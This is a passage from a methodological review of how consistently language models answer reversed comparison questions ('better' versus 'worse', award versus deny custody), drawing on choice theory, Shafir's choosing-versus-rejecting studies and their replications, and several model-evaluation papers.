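| Which is worse, A or C? | A | C beats A |

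The third answer completes a cycle. The model picks A over C, consistent with its ranking, but the question was which action is worse, so the researcher reasonably counts the answer against A.

Now suppose the researcher asks about all three pairs with "worse", and the model names A, B and A. The researcher records that B beats A, C beats B and C beats A. This gives the ranking C, B, A, which is the reverse of the model's ranking. Because the comparisons don't form a cycle, they pass a transitivity check even though every one is the wrong way around.

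There are eight ways to assign the two polarities to the three pairs. Two of them produce a cycle, one leaves the ranking correct, and the other five produce a ranking that is wrong but transitive. A researcher who picks the polarity of each question at random will therefore find cycles in a quarter of all such triples. A model that answers at random also produces cycles in a quarter of triples, so this measure cannot distinguish a model with a completely stable ranking from one with no preferences.

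A model can score high on transitivity and low on reversal, so a high transitivity score is no reason to skip the reversal test. When Liu and colleagues had the small open model Mistral-7B compare summaries for coherence, 95.1% of the five-summary sets they sampled had no cycles, but its judgments reversed correctly in only 51.2% of comparisons. These were not moral judgments, and low reversal can have causes other than polarity blindness.

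Researchers can avoid this problem by asking both which is worse and which is better for each pair, and computing the excess share before building any ranking. If the researcher had also asked which of A and C is better, the model would have named A both times, and its excess share for A would have been 1.

### How many runs and how many dilemmas

An excess share computed from a few answers is mostly noise. If an undecided model gives ten answers to each question, its excess share has a standard error of 0.22, so a value of 0.20 or −0.30 could easily be chance. With 100 answers to each question, the standard error is 0.07. In the two-by-two table above, with 100 answers per cell, the average excess of 0.10 would have a standard error of just under 0.05 and be borderline, while the position effect of 0.20 would be clear.

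If researchers ignore the sign and report the average size of the excess over many pairs, noise will inflate that average. The undecided model with ten answers to each question has a true excess of zero on every pair, but the average size of its measured excess would be about 0.18. The same calculation for a model known to be complementary gives a baseline for comparison.

More runs can only remove the noise within each pair. Suppose a researcher has 20 pairs, and the true excess share varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even if the researcher knows each pair's excess exactly, the average has a standard error of about 0.06 as an estimate for moral pairs of that kind. If the researcher collects 100,000 answers, half to each question, and treats them as independent, the standard error appears to be 0.003. An average excess of 0.08 would then seem beyond doubt, even though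 a different set of 20 pairs could easily have given zero.

Huang therefore treats the dilemma, not the call to the model, as the unit of evidence. The experiment made 1.35 million calls, but each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas. To get an interval, Huang uses a *bootstrap*. A program repeatedly draws 18 dilemmas at random from the 18, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. An effect that depends on two or three unusual dilemmas gets a wide interval, because many draws leave those dilemmas out.

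This only covers uncertainty about dilemmas. Huang's intervals hold the wordings fixed, so they don't cover how the results might change with different phrasing. The experiment partly makes up for this by using 12 matched pairs of wordings per dilemma, where the two wordings in each pair differ only in the verb. A study of "better" and "worse" could do the same by varying the instructions and the surrounding sentence across pairs, and changing only that one word within each pair. If a researcher only wants to know how a model behaves on 20 particular dilemmas, the uncertainty over calls is the right one to report.

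### Best and worst among three or more options

So far each question has offered two options, and the option that isn't better is worse. With three or more options, the two questions ask for the best and the worst, and most options can be neither.

In the earlier example of the teacher with three options, suppose a model randomly picks one of these rankings of the actions on each run and answers according to it.

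| Ranking | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Report, deal privately, look away | 50% |
| Deal privately, report, look away | 30% |
| Deal privately, look away, report | 20% |

Reporting is best in 50% of runs and worst in 20%, so its excess share is −0.30. The negative value comes from the other 30% of runs, in which reporting came in the middle, and is not a fault in the model. Even a perfectly consistent model would have an excess share of −1 for an option that always comes second.

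A consistent respondent still has to satisfy an equation, but a longer one. As de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, show, the chance that an option is the worst of three is

1 − (chance that it beats the second option) − (chance that it beats the third) + (chance that it beats both).

In the example, reporting beats the private route in 50% of runs, beats looking away in 80% and beats both in 50%. The formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the share of runs in which reporting ranks worst. To test a model, a researcher could ask it for the best of three options, the better of each pair and the worst of three, then compare the actual share of "worst" answers with the predicted share. The prediction assumes that the model draws on the same mix of rankings for all of these questions, which is the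 assumption a test of polarity is meant to check. De Palma and Kilani acknowledge that real respondents may not do this.

A positive excess share is a sign that the two answers don't match, however many options there are. No ranking of two or more options puts the same option both first and last, so an option's "best" and "worst" shares can't add up to more than 100% if both come from the same mix of rankings.

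Psychologists found a stranger problem when they asked people to rank whole lists. A person can build a ranking from the top, by choosing the best option and then the best of the rest, or from the bottom, starting with the worst. You would expect a given ranking to be equally likely either way. According to *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce discovered in 1959 that this expectation conflicts with his own theory of choice. *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) extended the result.

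In Luce's theory, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Each option therefore has a weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. If reporting has a weight of 4, dealing with the matter privately 2 and looking away 1, reporting is chosen as best of the three with probability 4/7 and over the private route with probability 4/6. If the answers about each pair are complementary, the weights for choosing the *worst* option must be the reciprocals, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive choices gives the chance of each ranking.

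| Ranking, best to worst | Built from the best | Built from the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Report, private, look away | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Report, look away, private | 19.0% | 22.9% |
| Private, report, look away | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Private, look away, report | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Look away, report, private | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Look away, private, report | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Four of the six rankings have different probabilities in the two columns, even though the answers about every pair are fully consistent. A ranking has the same probability in both columns exactly when the square of the middle option's weight equals the product of the other two weights. This is true for the two rankings with dealing privately in the middle, since 2² = 4 × 1, but false for the other four. The columns agree on all six rankings only if all three weights are equal, so only a respondent who is completely indifferent satisfies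 all of the assumptions.

Yellott identifies three assumptions behind this result: choices and rankings come from the same underlying random values, a person ranks options through a series of independent choices, and the direction of ranking makes no difference. Each seems reasonable by itself. De Palma and Kilani reach a similar impossibility result without assuming independent choices. They show that if Luce's rule about odds holds for both "best" and "worst" answers, and both come from the same probability distribution over rankings, then every option must be equally likely to be chosen.

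The conflict comes from the random errors that Luce's theory implies. A respondent can be modeled as adding a random error to each option's usual value and picking the option with the highest total. Luce's rule corresponds to errors with a slightly lopsided distribution, which has a longer tail on one side. Ranking from the worst reverses the errors, and a lopsided distribution isn't the same when reversed. Yellott proves that the direction doesn't matter if the distribution is symmetrical, like the bell curve that L. L. Thurstone used in his 1927 theory of comparative judgment. With such a distribution, however, the ranking no longer breaks down into independent choices.

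Later work studied "best" and "worst" answers in their own right. Marley (1965), in *Some Probabilistic Models of Simple Choice and Ranking*, a thesis that Luce supervised, developed parts of the existing theory of preference. De Palma and Kilani trace models of best and worst choices to an article that Marley published in 1968. Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed several overlapping classes of these models, including some for surveys in which people pick the best and the worst item from the same list. In the version that most software uses, a respondent picks the best item by Luce's rule, then picks the worst of the remaining items by the same rule with the values reversed.

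Yellott's computer search found that, for three options, the gap between the two directions never exceeds five percentage points, and he thought a gap that small was practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That was a fair judgment about human subjects, who can't rank the same three actions hundreds of times without remembering their earlier answers. A language model can do so in separate conversations, and about 900 rankings in each direction would make the largest gap in the table twice its standard error. A researcher who found such a gap could easily take it for a failure to treat "best" and "worst" as opposites, when it might only reflect how the model's answers vary. This problem doesn't arise when each question compares only two options.

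## Choosing and rejecting in people, and the same tasks given to models

Psychologists have spent more than thirty years studying a change of wording closely related to the better/worse swap. They describe two options, then ask some people to choose one and others to reject one. Rejecting one of two options leaves the other, so the two groups should favor any given option equally often. Chen and Proctor, in *Role of Accentuation in the Selection/Rejection Task Framing Effect*, call this *procedure invariance* and describe it as a basic assumption of rational theories of choice. All of the evidence in this section is about this related change and not the better/worse swap itself, because people in these studies decide what to do with the options instead of judging which is better or worse.

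### Shafir's custody problem

In the best-known example, from *Choosing versus rejecting* (Shafir, 1993), American undergraduates imagined serving on the jury in a custody case between the parents of one child after a messy divorce. Parent A is average in income, health and working hours, gets along reasonably well with the child and has a fairly stable social life. Parent B has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work travel and minor health problems. Parent B is the *enriched option*, the one with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks.

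Some of the 170 participants said which parent they would award sole custody to, and the others said which parent they would deny it to. Parent B got 64% of the awards and 55% of the denials. The excess share, the sum of those two shares minus one, is 0.19. Its standard error is about 0.08, so chance would rarely produce an excess this large, but the true value could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.34.

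Each person in the experiment answered only one question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But we can assume that each person had a definite answer to both. If 64% would award custody to Parent B and 55% would deny it to Parent B, then at least 19% would do both. This minimum is the excess share, the amount by which the two percentages together exceed 100%.

Exactly one parent gets sole custody, so awarding it to one is the same as denying it to the other. This avoids the problem with "save" and "sacrifice", which describe different acts. "Deny" may still sound harsher than "award", and a juror may feel that denying custody calls for a stronger reason.

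Shafir's explanation relies on a principle of *compatibility*, by which a feature counts for more when it fits the answer the task calls for. Advantages weigh more when people are looking for a reason to choose an option, drawbacks weigh more when they are looking for a reason to reject one, and the enriched option has more of both.

Suppose a juror gives Parent B 4 points for advantages and subtracts 4 for drawbacks, which ties Parent B with Parent A at zero. If choosing makes advantages count for a quarter more, Parent B scores 5 − 4 = 1 and gets custody. If rejecting makes drawbacks count for a quarter more, Parent B scores 4 − 5 = −1 and loses custody. A juror who gave Parent B 6 points for advantages and subtracted only 2 for drawbacks would favor Parent B under either question, so the effect changes only the answers of jurors who are close to undecided.

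Shafir reported the same pattern in seven other problems, about vacations, college courses, lotteries, ice cream and political candidates. In each problem, the share of people who chose the enriched option and the share who rejected it added up to more than 100%.

### A rival explanation

In 1995 Yoav Ganzach found the opposite, according to *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021). His participants favored the enriched option more when rejecting than when choosing. Shafir's principle doesn't allow for this, because it predicts a positive excess share for the enriched option in every pair.

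Douglas Wedell proposed an explanation in 1997 that could account for both sets of results. On his *accentuation* account, people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options weigh more heavily when they choose. People therefore favor the enriched option more when choosing than when rejecting if it is the more attractive one overall, and less if it is the less attractive one.

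Using the same arithmetic, suppose choosing multiplies the whole difference between the parents by 1.5, while rejecting leaves it unchanged. When people choose, a 4-point lead for Parent B becomes a 6-point lead, a 4-point deficit becomes a 6-point deficit, and a tie remains a tie. The table shows the excess share that each account predicts for the enriched option.

| The enriched option is | Compatibility | Accentuation |
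|---|---|---|
| More attractive overall | Positive | Positive |
| About equally attractive | Positive | About zero |
| Less attractive overall | Positive | Negative |

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly for unattractive enriched options. They also differ on whether a majority can choose Parent B both when asked to award custody and when asked to deny it. Accentuation can strengthen a preference but can't reverse it, so it rules this out. Shafir's jurors showed this pattern, but only about half of the 170 were asked to deny custody, and the 55% majority in that group could easily be chance.

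Shafir's problem about political candidates is harder to explain with Wedell's accentuation account. The enriched candidate was very unpopular, so accentuation predicts that he should do even worse among participants asked to choose a candidate than among those asked to reject one. He did better, with 21% of the choosing group voting for him and only 8% of the rejecting group sparing him (92% voted against him). The difference is too large to put down to chance in a sample of 398. This result supports compatibility, provided that it replicates.

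### What happened in the replications

The largest test of the custody problem was part of Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which many laboratories repeated published psychology experiments. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) report its results alongside their own in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. Among 7,901 participants, 45.5% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 47.6% denied it. The excess share was −0.07, opposite in sign to Shafir's and more than six standard errors from zero.

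The effect is small, however, with a Cohen's d of −0.13. Cohen's d expresses an effect in standardized units so that studies can be compared, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Shafir's original custody result is between 0.35 and 0.39, depending on who calculates it. The negative effect also doesn't fit either account well. Compatibility predicts a positive excess, while accentuation predicts almost none because participants were nearly evenly split between the parents.

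Position bias among participants could also explain the result. In a 2018 reply, Shafir objected that Many Labs 2 had not varied the order of the options. The standard wording lists the average parent first, so a slight tendency to name the first parent would lower the enriched parent's share of both awards and denials. A drop of 3.5 percentage points under each question would produce the whole excess of −0.07.

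Shafir also objected that the project had tested only one of his eight problems, and that features such as a parent's work travel might have changed in meaning since the early 1990s. Chandrashekar and colleagues addressed much of this in a larger set of tests. They gave all eight problems, in the original wording, to 1,026 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person either chose an option in all eight problems or rejected one in all eight. The first two numbers in each pair of columns below are the shares of people choosing and rejecting the enriched option.

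| Problem | Shafir: chose / rejected | Excess share | Replication: chose / rejected | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64% / 55% | +0.19 | 54.3% / 47.5% | +0.02 |
| Vacation | 67% / 48% | +0.15 | 44.4% / 51.4% | −0.04 |
| College course | 75% / 35% | +0.10 | 54.5% / 40.6% | −0.05 |
| Lottery (Problem 4) | 75% / 50% | +0.25 | 81.7% / 31.3% | +0.13 |
| Lottery (Problem 5) | 77% / 40% | +0.17 | 85.2% / 33.4% | +0.19 |
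| Ice cream | 72% / 45% | +0.17 | 56.4% / 46.9% | +0.03 |
| Candidates | 21% / 92% | +0.13 | 9.3% / 70.9% | −0.20 |
| Three lotteries (Problem 8) | 61% / 56% | +0.17 | 68.1% / 43.6% | +0.12 |

The custody effect disappeared, with an excess of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03, which is compatible with zero but not with 0.19. Chandrashekar and colleagues calculate that their custody data are nearly eight times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one in Shafir's direction. The results for the two ordinary lottery problems replicated. The result for the candidates reversed and now matches what accentuation predicts for an unattractive option.

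The last row of the table needs explaining because Chandrashekar and colleagues report a rejection share of 21.8% and count the problem as a result in the opposite direction from the original. The problem has three lotteries, and participants either chose one or rejected two, one after the other. The published test statistics match a calculation that counts rejections, two per person, instead of people. Nobody can reject the same lottery twice, so 21.8% of rejections means that 43.6% of people rejected the enriched lottery. Shafir's 56% must be a share of people, since no lottery can account for more than half of the rejections. When the replication is also counted by people, it has an excess of +0.12, in the same direction as the original.

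Even with this correction, the results don't support the original finding overall. Chandrashekar and colleagues found an average effect of d = −0.01 across all eight problems, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 in Shafir's data, depending on the test. Recounting the last problem would raise their average to only about 0.05. But it would change how many problems support Shafir from two to three, and how many go against him from two to one. The other four show no clear effect.

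#### Evidence for accentuation

Chandrashekar and colleagues then tested Wedell's account on the seven problems with two options. They measured each enriched option's attractiveness by the share of all participants who favored it, which ranged from 19% for the candidate to 76% for one of the lotteries. As Wedell's account predicts, participants favored the popular enriched options more often when choosing than when rejecting, and the unpopular one less often. The link between popularity and the effect of the wording was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it held when they measured attractiveness by each person's own ratings, from "very bad" to "very good".

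The ratings themselves were almost the same in both groups. People who had just rejected an option considered the enriched one about as good as people who had just chosen did, even in problems where the answers differed by 13 to 20 percentage points. The wording seems to have changed which option people picked more than what they thought of the options. (They gave the ratings after answering, so some may have adjusted them to match.)

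Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, returned to the dispute thirty years after his own experiments and sided with Wedell. He compares Shafir's data with the replication and argues that together they are informative, even though the replication failed to reproduce Shafir's result. He notes that Wedell's explanation is based on motivation, in that people want a good reason for what they choose and feel less need for one for what they reject.

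Polarity blindness is a simpler explanation for the replication data. People who overlook the word "reject" name the option they like, which produces the same signs as accentuation. If the people asked to choose answered correctly and some of those asked to reject made this mistake, the three problems with the most lopsided preferences imply error rates of 21%, 26% and 24%. A single error rate of about a quarter comes close to fitting all three. Guessing by about half of the people asked to reject would fit equally well.

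A quarter is a lot of people to misread a question, particularly when eight questions in a row ask them to reject something. Excluding participants who failed attention checks also made no difference to Chandrashekar and colleagues' results. And misreading can't explain Shafir's result with candidates, where people rejected the unpopular option even more often than the choices implied. But neither the replication nor the ratings rule out misreading, since someone who misreads a question has no reason to rate the options differently.

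The evidence supports a narrower claim than Shafir's original one. Choosing and rejecting can give different answers, and the gap can be large when most people prefer the same option. There is no good evidence that enriched options generally attract both more choices and more rejections. Two replications with nearly 9,000 people in total did not find this for the custody problem, the only one of the eight problems that closely resembles a moral dilemma. This human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a positive excess share in moral pairs, and almost no information about "better" and "worse".

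### The custody problem given to language models

Park and colleagues gave 14 of the Many Labs 2 experiments, including the custody problem, to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model usually known as GPT-3.5. They ran each version of the custody question 520 times in separate calls and kept the 857 answers that followed the required format. The model chose the enriched parent in 95.8% of answers when asked which parent should be awarded custody, and in 100% when asked which should be denied it.

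| Respondents | Awarded to enriched parent | Denied to enriched parent | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's students | 64% | 55% | +0.19 |
| Many Labs 2 participants | 45.5% | 47.6% | −0.07 |
| Mechanical Turk participants | 54.3% | 47.5% | +0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.8% | 100% | +0.96 |

Park and colleagues count this as a successful replication of Shafir because the effect is significant and in the same direction. The label is fair by their criterion but generous, since the excess here is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1 and no group of people came close to that. Discarded answers can't explain the excess, which would still be about 0.6 even if all of them had been meant for the average parent.

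At least three faults could explain these shares. The model might have weighed advantages and drawbacks as Shafir proposes, but far more strongly. It might have treated "deny" as "award", in which case its tendency to choose the enriched parent would produce nearly the same numbers. Or it might have answered "Parent B" regardless of the question. The design can't separate these possibilities, because Park and colleagues did not rerun the custody problem with the parents in the opposite order.

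The researchers reversed the options in some other experiments, and this sometimes changed GPT-3.5's answers. When asked for its political orientation on a seven-point scale, the model nearly always picked the last option. It described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original scale and as strongly liberal in 99.3% with the scale reversed. When it had to choose between a 1% chance of kissing a favorite movie star and a 1% chance of $50, it always chose the kiss if the kiss came first, but only 54% of the time if the money came first. Order made little difference to some other answers. For example, it condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people in more than 99% of runs under either order.

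Three of the nine retested near-unanimous answers changed substantially with the order of the options. The model may therefore have a strong position bias in the custody problem. The movie star question is evidence against this, because there the model leaned toward the first of two options, while the enriched parent is second in the standard custody wording. Alternatively, the model may favor the letter "B".

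#### Four later models

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B) to see whether models could help researchers predict which findings would fail to replicate with people. They generated 1,000 answers for each experiment and varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

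Every effect that could be calculated for the custody problem was negative, meaning that the enriched parent got too few awards and denials combined. This matches Many Labs 2 but not Shafir's experiment or the GPT-3.5 results. Llama's effects were clearly different from zero at all four temperatures, with d between −0.42 and −1.04. Mistral's were significant at the two highest temperatures. GPT-4o had an effect of −15.73 in its only usable run, but with a p-value of 0.79. The formula can produce a figure that large when the answers hardly vary, so it is almost no guide to the size of the effect.

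At low temperatures the answers often varied so little that Saynova and colleagues could not calculate an effect. Unvarying answers can be perfectly complementary or completely contradictory, and we would need the award and denial shares to tell which.

Since Many Labs 2 had failed to replicate the custody effect, Saynova and colleagues count a model as correct if it doesn't show a significant effect in Shafir's direction. They also count runs without enough variation as failures to replicate. The models did well on the custody problem by this standard, but a model that always gave the same answer would have done just as well.

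The predictions are also less impressive than they sound. The best overall score was an F1 of 77%, for Mistral. (F1 combines precision, the share of findings marked as replicable that really were, with recall, the share of replicable findings that the model marked as such.) Guessing that every finding would replicate would score 78%, because nine of the 14 had replicated with people.

The two studies of models found opposite excesses for the same vignette. They used different models and prompts, and neither reports running the custody vignette with the parents in reverse order, so the difference could have several causes. All five models are now old. Their results show that a language model can give badly mismatched answers to "award" and "deny", but are a poor guide to how current models behave.

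### Simulated jurors and a model's own judgment

Park and colleagues, like Saynova and colleagues, were testing whether models could stand in for human participants. A good stand-in should reproduce the human results, including any inconsistency. A model that accurately simulated Shafir's students would award custody to the enriched parent 64% of the time and deny that parent custody 55% of the time. Its excess share of 0.19 would be a sign of accuracy, but the same excess would count against a model giving its own considered judgment of the two parents.

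GPT-3.5 failed both as a simulation of people and as a judge. Its response rates differed from those of the Many Labs 2 participants by about 50 percentage points on each question, and the two answers in nearly every pair contradicted each other.

The prompts don't make clear which task the model was performing. Park and colleagues told it to "answer a survey question" and return a single letter, without asking it to imitate a typical participant or to give its own view of what was best for the child. The vignette was addressed to "you" and added another role, that of an imagined juror. In a follow-up to the trolley question, Park and colleagues assigned the model a random age, gender, religion, ethnicity and education, and it still condemned the push in all 982 runs. They did not try this with the custody problem.

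Simulation can also create an excess if a model has learned how people answered and always gives the most common answer. Most of Shafir's students who were asked to award custody chose Parent B, and so did most of those asked to deny it. The model would therefore name Parent B every time, and the human excess of 0.19 would become 1. If the model had learned the Many Labs 2 results instead, it would name Parent A every time, because narrow majorities chose Parent A for both questions. The excess for Parent B would then go from −0.07 to −1.

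This would explain why GPT-3.5 resembled an extreme version of Shafir's students while the later models leaned toward the Many Labs 2 results. Neither experiment tests this conjecture, but it shows that a model could give very inconsistent answers without weighing any advantages or drawbacks, if it always gave the answer that a modest majority of people chose for each of the two questions.

### Whether the models had seen the problem before

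The models' training text probably included the human results. By 2021 Shafir's article had more than 640 citations, and many of the works that cite it probably summarize its main finding, that people both choose and reject the enriched option. In 2018 Many Labs 2 published the opposite result. Any of the five models could have been trained on text containing the custody vignette, the original finding and the failed replication. Park and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3.5's answers reflect learned concepts or memorized text.

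The other experiments are some evidence against simple recall. In a famous problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people are more willing to cross town for a discount on a cheap item than for the same discount on an expensive one. GPT-3.5 chose to make the trip in every run, whichever item was on sale. In an experiment about tempting fate, it showed a large effect in the opposite direction from the original finding, which Many Labs 2 had confirmed. A model recalling published results should have matched them better in both cases. However, GPT-3.5 could have memorized one problem and not the others, and a pattern learned from similar text can affect an answer without the model reproducing any particular study.

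A new vignette with the same structure would be a better test. For example, a school has one scholarship and two finalists. One is an average student in every respect. The other has outstanding grades and looks after a disabled brother, but has been suspended for fighting and misses a lot of classes. The researcher would ask which student should get the scholarship and, in separate conversations, which should be refused it. Each question would be asked with both orders and both labelings. The researcher could also ask which award would be morally better and which morally worse, to bring the test closer to moral judgment.

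The reason for the suspension could range across versions from something trivial to a serious assault, so that the enriched student goes from clearly preferable to clearly worse. If compatibility is right, the enriched student should have a positive excess share throughout. Under either accentuation or a tendency to overlook "refused", the excess should change from positive to negative as the suspension becomes more serious. A habit of naming the second student would give the enriched student a positive excess when listed second and a negative one when listed first. If the model had only remembered what people said about Parent B, the custody problem should produce a much larger excess than the scholarship problem.

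## Replacing "better" with "worse" in comparisons that are not moral

The custody studies replaced a juror's decision to award with a decision to deny. Outside ethics, researchers have made a simpler change by asking which of two items is better and then which is worse, or which is larger and then which is smaller. The items are summaries, exam answers, rivers and household expenses. Many of the questions have a correct answer, so when a model's two answers conflict, the researcher can tell which one is wrong. These experiments best isolate the effect of swapping the word, but they don't show how models make moral judgments.

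### Better and worse summaries

Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 or earlier on three tasks. They gave each model every pair of items in both orders. They scored negation invariance as the share of comparisons in which the model reversed its answer when the question was reversed and the order and letters stayed the same. The last column gives the range of scores when the models answered without reasoning first.

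| Task | Original question | Reversed question | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of a text | Which has better coherence? | Which has worse coherence? | 48.9% (Llama-3-8B), 84.9% (Deepseek-chat-v2) |
| Search results | Which is more relevant? | Which is less relevant? | 39.4% (Phi-3-mini), 89.2% (Deepseek-chat-v2) |
| Events in a story | Does X happen later than Y? | Does X happen earlier than Y? | 49.7% (Llama-2-7B), 91.1% (Deepseek-chat-v2) |

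Only the summary task replaces "better" with "worse". The other two tasks use other words to reverse a comparison, and the story task also uses yes/no answers. If two events happen at the same time, "no" is the right answer to both the original question and its reverse, so a model can lose points on the story task without contradicting itself.

Scores near 50% are hard to interpret. Suppose a model picks the same summary as better, whichever order the two are shown in. The table shows its score for different ways of answering the "worse" question.

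| Response to "which is worse?" | Negation invariance | Pairs where it names the same summary as worse in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the other summary | 100% | 100% |
| Always overlooks "worse" | 0% | 100% |
| Overlooks "worse" for half of the pairs | 50% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 50% | 0% |

A score of 50% can therefore come from polarity blindness on half of the pairs, from guessing, or from always answering with the same letter. The last column would distinguish these causes. Liu and colleagues had the answers needed to fill it in, because they asked the reversed question in both orders, but their commutativity score covers only the original question.

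Their other scores do narrow down the possible causes for Llama-3-8B. When asked which summary was better, the model named the same one in both orders for 76.1% of pairs and agreed with human annotators in 67.8% of comparisons, so it wasn't guessing. When asked which was worse, it failed to reverse its answer in 51.1% of comparisons. Even if every comparison in the order-dependent pairs (23.9%) failed, there are still at least 27% of all comparisons in which the model preferred a summary in both orders and then called the same summary worse. Position bias in its answers to "better" can't explain those failures. Something went wrong when the question said "worse", though it could have been any of the faults in the table.

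Mistral-7B scored almost the same, 51.2%, but possibly for a different reason. Its preference changed with the order of the summaries in 40.1% of pairs. If it named the same position in answer to both questions in those pairs, that alone would account for most of the 48.8 points it lost. It would also help explain why its rankings contained so few cycles, because a model that always names the first summary reproduces the order in which the researchers listed the summaries and so never produces a cycle.

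A high reversal score can also be misleading. Llama-2-13B reversed correctly in 84.0% of comparisons, nearly as often as Deepseek-chat-v2, but it named the same summary in both orders for only 59.3% of pairs. A model that always answers "A" to "better" and "B" to "worse" would score 100% on reversal, whatever the summaries contained. Llama-2-13B wasn't that extreme, but in at least about a quarter of its comparisons it correctly reversed a preference that depended on the order. Negation invariance needs to be reported with a measure of position bias, because a model can score well by understanding the word "worse" without having a stable view of the summaries.

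#### Reasoning and training

Liu and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before answering, which did not reliably help. In the summary task, five models' scores rose and five fell. Llama-3-8B improved from 48.9% to 61.2%, while Llama-2-13B dropped from 84.0% to 40.3% and Phi-3-mini from 75.1% to 43.0%. The average across the ten models fell from 71% to 64% for summaries and from 78% to 73% for search results, but rose from 72% to 76% for events.

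The researchers suspect that reasoning lets a model's standard vary from one comparison to the next. If so, some of the mismatches would occur because the model judged coherence by different standards in the two conversations, not because it misread "worse". The models tested were ordinary chat models instructed to reason, so the result is weak evidence about later models trained specifically to reason.

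Training had a clearer effect. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3-8B on people's judgments of which of two summaries was better, after removing contradictions from the data and adding comparisons that followed logically from the rest. The trained model agreed with people 70.1% of the time, up from 64.3%, and chose the same summary in either order for 91.2% of pairs, up from 70.2%. Its reversal score fell from 63.8% to 60.8%, but rose to 87.9% when the researchers added reversed questions to the training data. In a second experiment, with search results, the score went from 64.7% to 63.1% without reversed questions and to 85.5% with them.

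This is the strongest evidence in the study that answering "which is better" consistently is a separate skill from answering "which is worse". The training made the model's preferences more stable, so it had more opportunities to reverse its answer correctly when the wording changed, but it still failed as often as before.

#### Ranking from the best and from the worst

In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the four options in each of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions, once from most to least favored and once from least to most. This is related to the better/worse swap but is harder, since the model has to order all four options.

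The two rankings matched completely for only 28.3% of questions with GPT-3.5, the lowest result, and 44.6% with GPT-4o, the highest. Exam questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, and often no wrong answer is better than another, so much of the mismatch may come from ordering the wrong answers arbitrarily. Comparing only the option ranked best is a fairer test. That option changed with the direction of ranking for 14.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 38.6% with GPT-3.5.

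### Asking a model judge for the worse answer

Developers often use one language model to compare answers from others, and they normally ask it which answer is better. In *GRP*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) instead asked which answer was worse and took the other to be better, a method they call Goal-Reversed Prompting. Only the word "worse" and the verdict labels change in the prompt, so this directly tests the swap on judgments of answer quality.

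The main test used 350 pairs of GPT-4o's answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding in which one answer is objectively better. Each judge first wrote its own answer to the question, then compared the two candidates with it. The judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it favored the right answer both times. A tie counted as wrong.

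| Judge | Accuracy when asked for the better answer | Accuracy when asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.71% | 66.23% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 57.14% | 59.43% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 60.00% | 66.00% |

These are net gains of about 16, 8 and 21 pairs, and the published tables give no margins of error. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on 270 pairs of answers written by Claude-3.5-Sonnet, and the same judges, in the same order, gained 0.74, 6.00 and 1.85 points. With a shorter prompt and the original 350 pairs, the gains were between 4.3 and 4.8 points. All nine differences favor asking for the worse answer. They aren't independent, because they share judges and many questions, but a consistent advantage for asking for the better answer looks unlikely with these models.

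The researchers' figures give mixed support to two of their other conclusions, that stronger judges gain more and that the gains are concentrated in math and reasoning. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the weakest of the three judges in the table, gained the most on Claude's answers. GPT-4o improved most on knowledge questions, by about 7 points, and got slightly worse at math.

#### Accuracy is not agreement

A gain in accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's answers to the two questions agree. GPT-4o was right on 216 of the 350 pairs when asked for the better answer and on 232 when asked for the worse one. It could have been right both times on as many as 216 pairs (62%) or as few as 98 (28%), so the change of wording may have affected almost none of its correct verdicts or most of them. Song and colleagues do not report the overlap, which would require comparing the verdicts pair by pair.

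Under the strict rule about order, accuracy can also rise because a judge has become less sensitive to order, even if it is no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose a judge is right in 70% of individual verdicts. It gets credit for 70% of pairs if it makes its mistakes on the same pairs in both orders, but only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, if its mistakes in one order are unrelated to its mistakes in the other. Song and colleagues found that the judges' verdicts tended to change with the order less often when the question asked for the worse answer, and they attribute part of the gain to this.

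The verdict labels also make the test unsuitable for detecting polarity blindness. A judge that rates answer A worse has to write "B>A", which still puts the better answer first. A judge that overlooked the word "worse" and wrote down its usual ranking would produce the same label and get full credit. This is a sensible safeguard when the goal is accurate grading, but a bare "A" or "B" is more informative about whether the judge understood the question.

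### Larger and smaller

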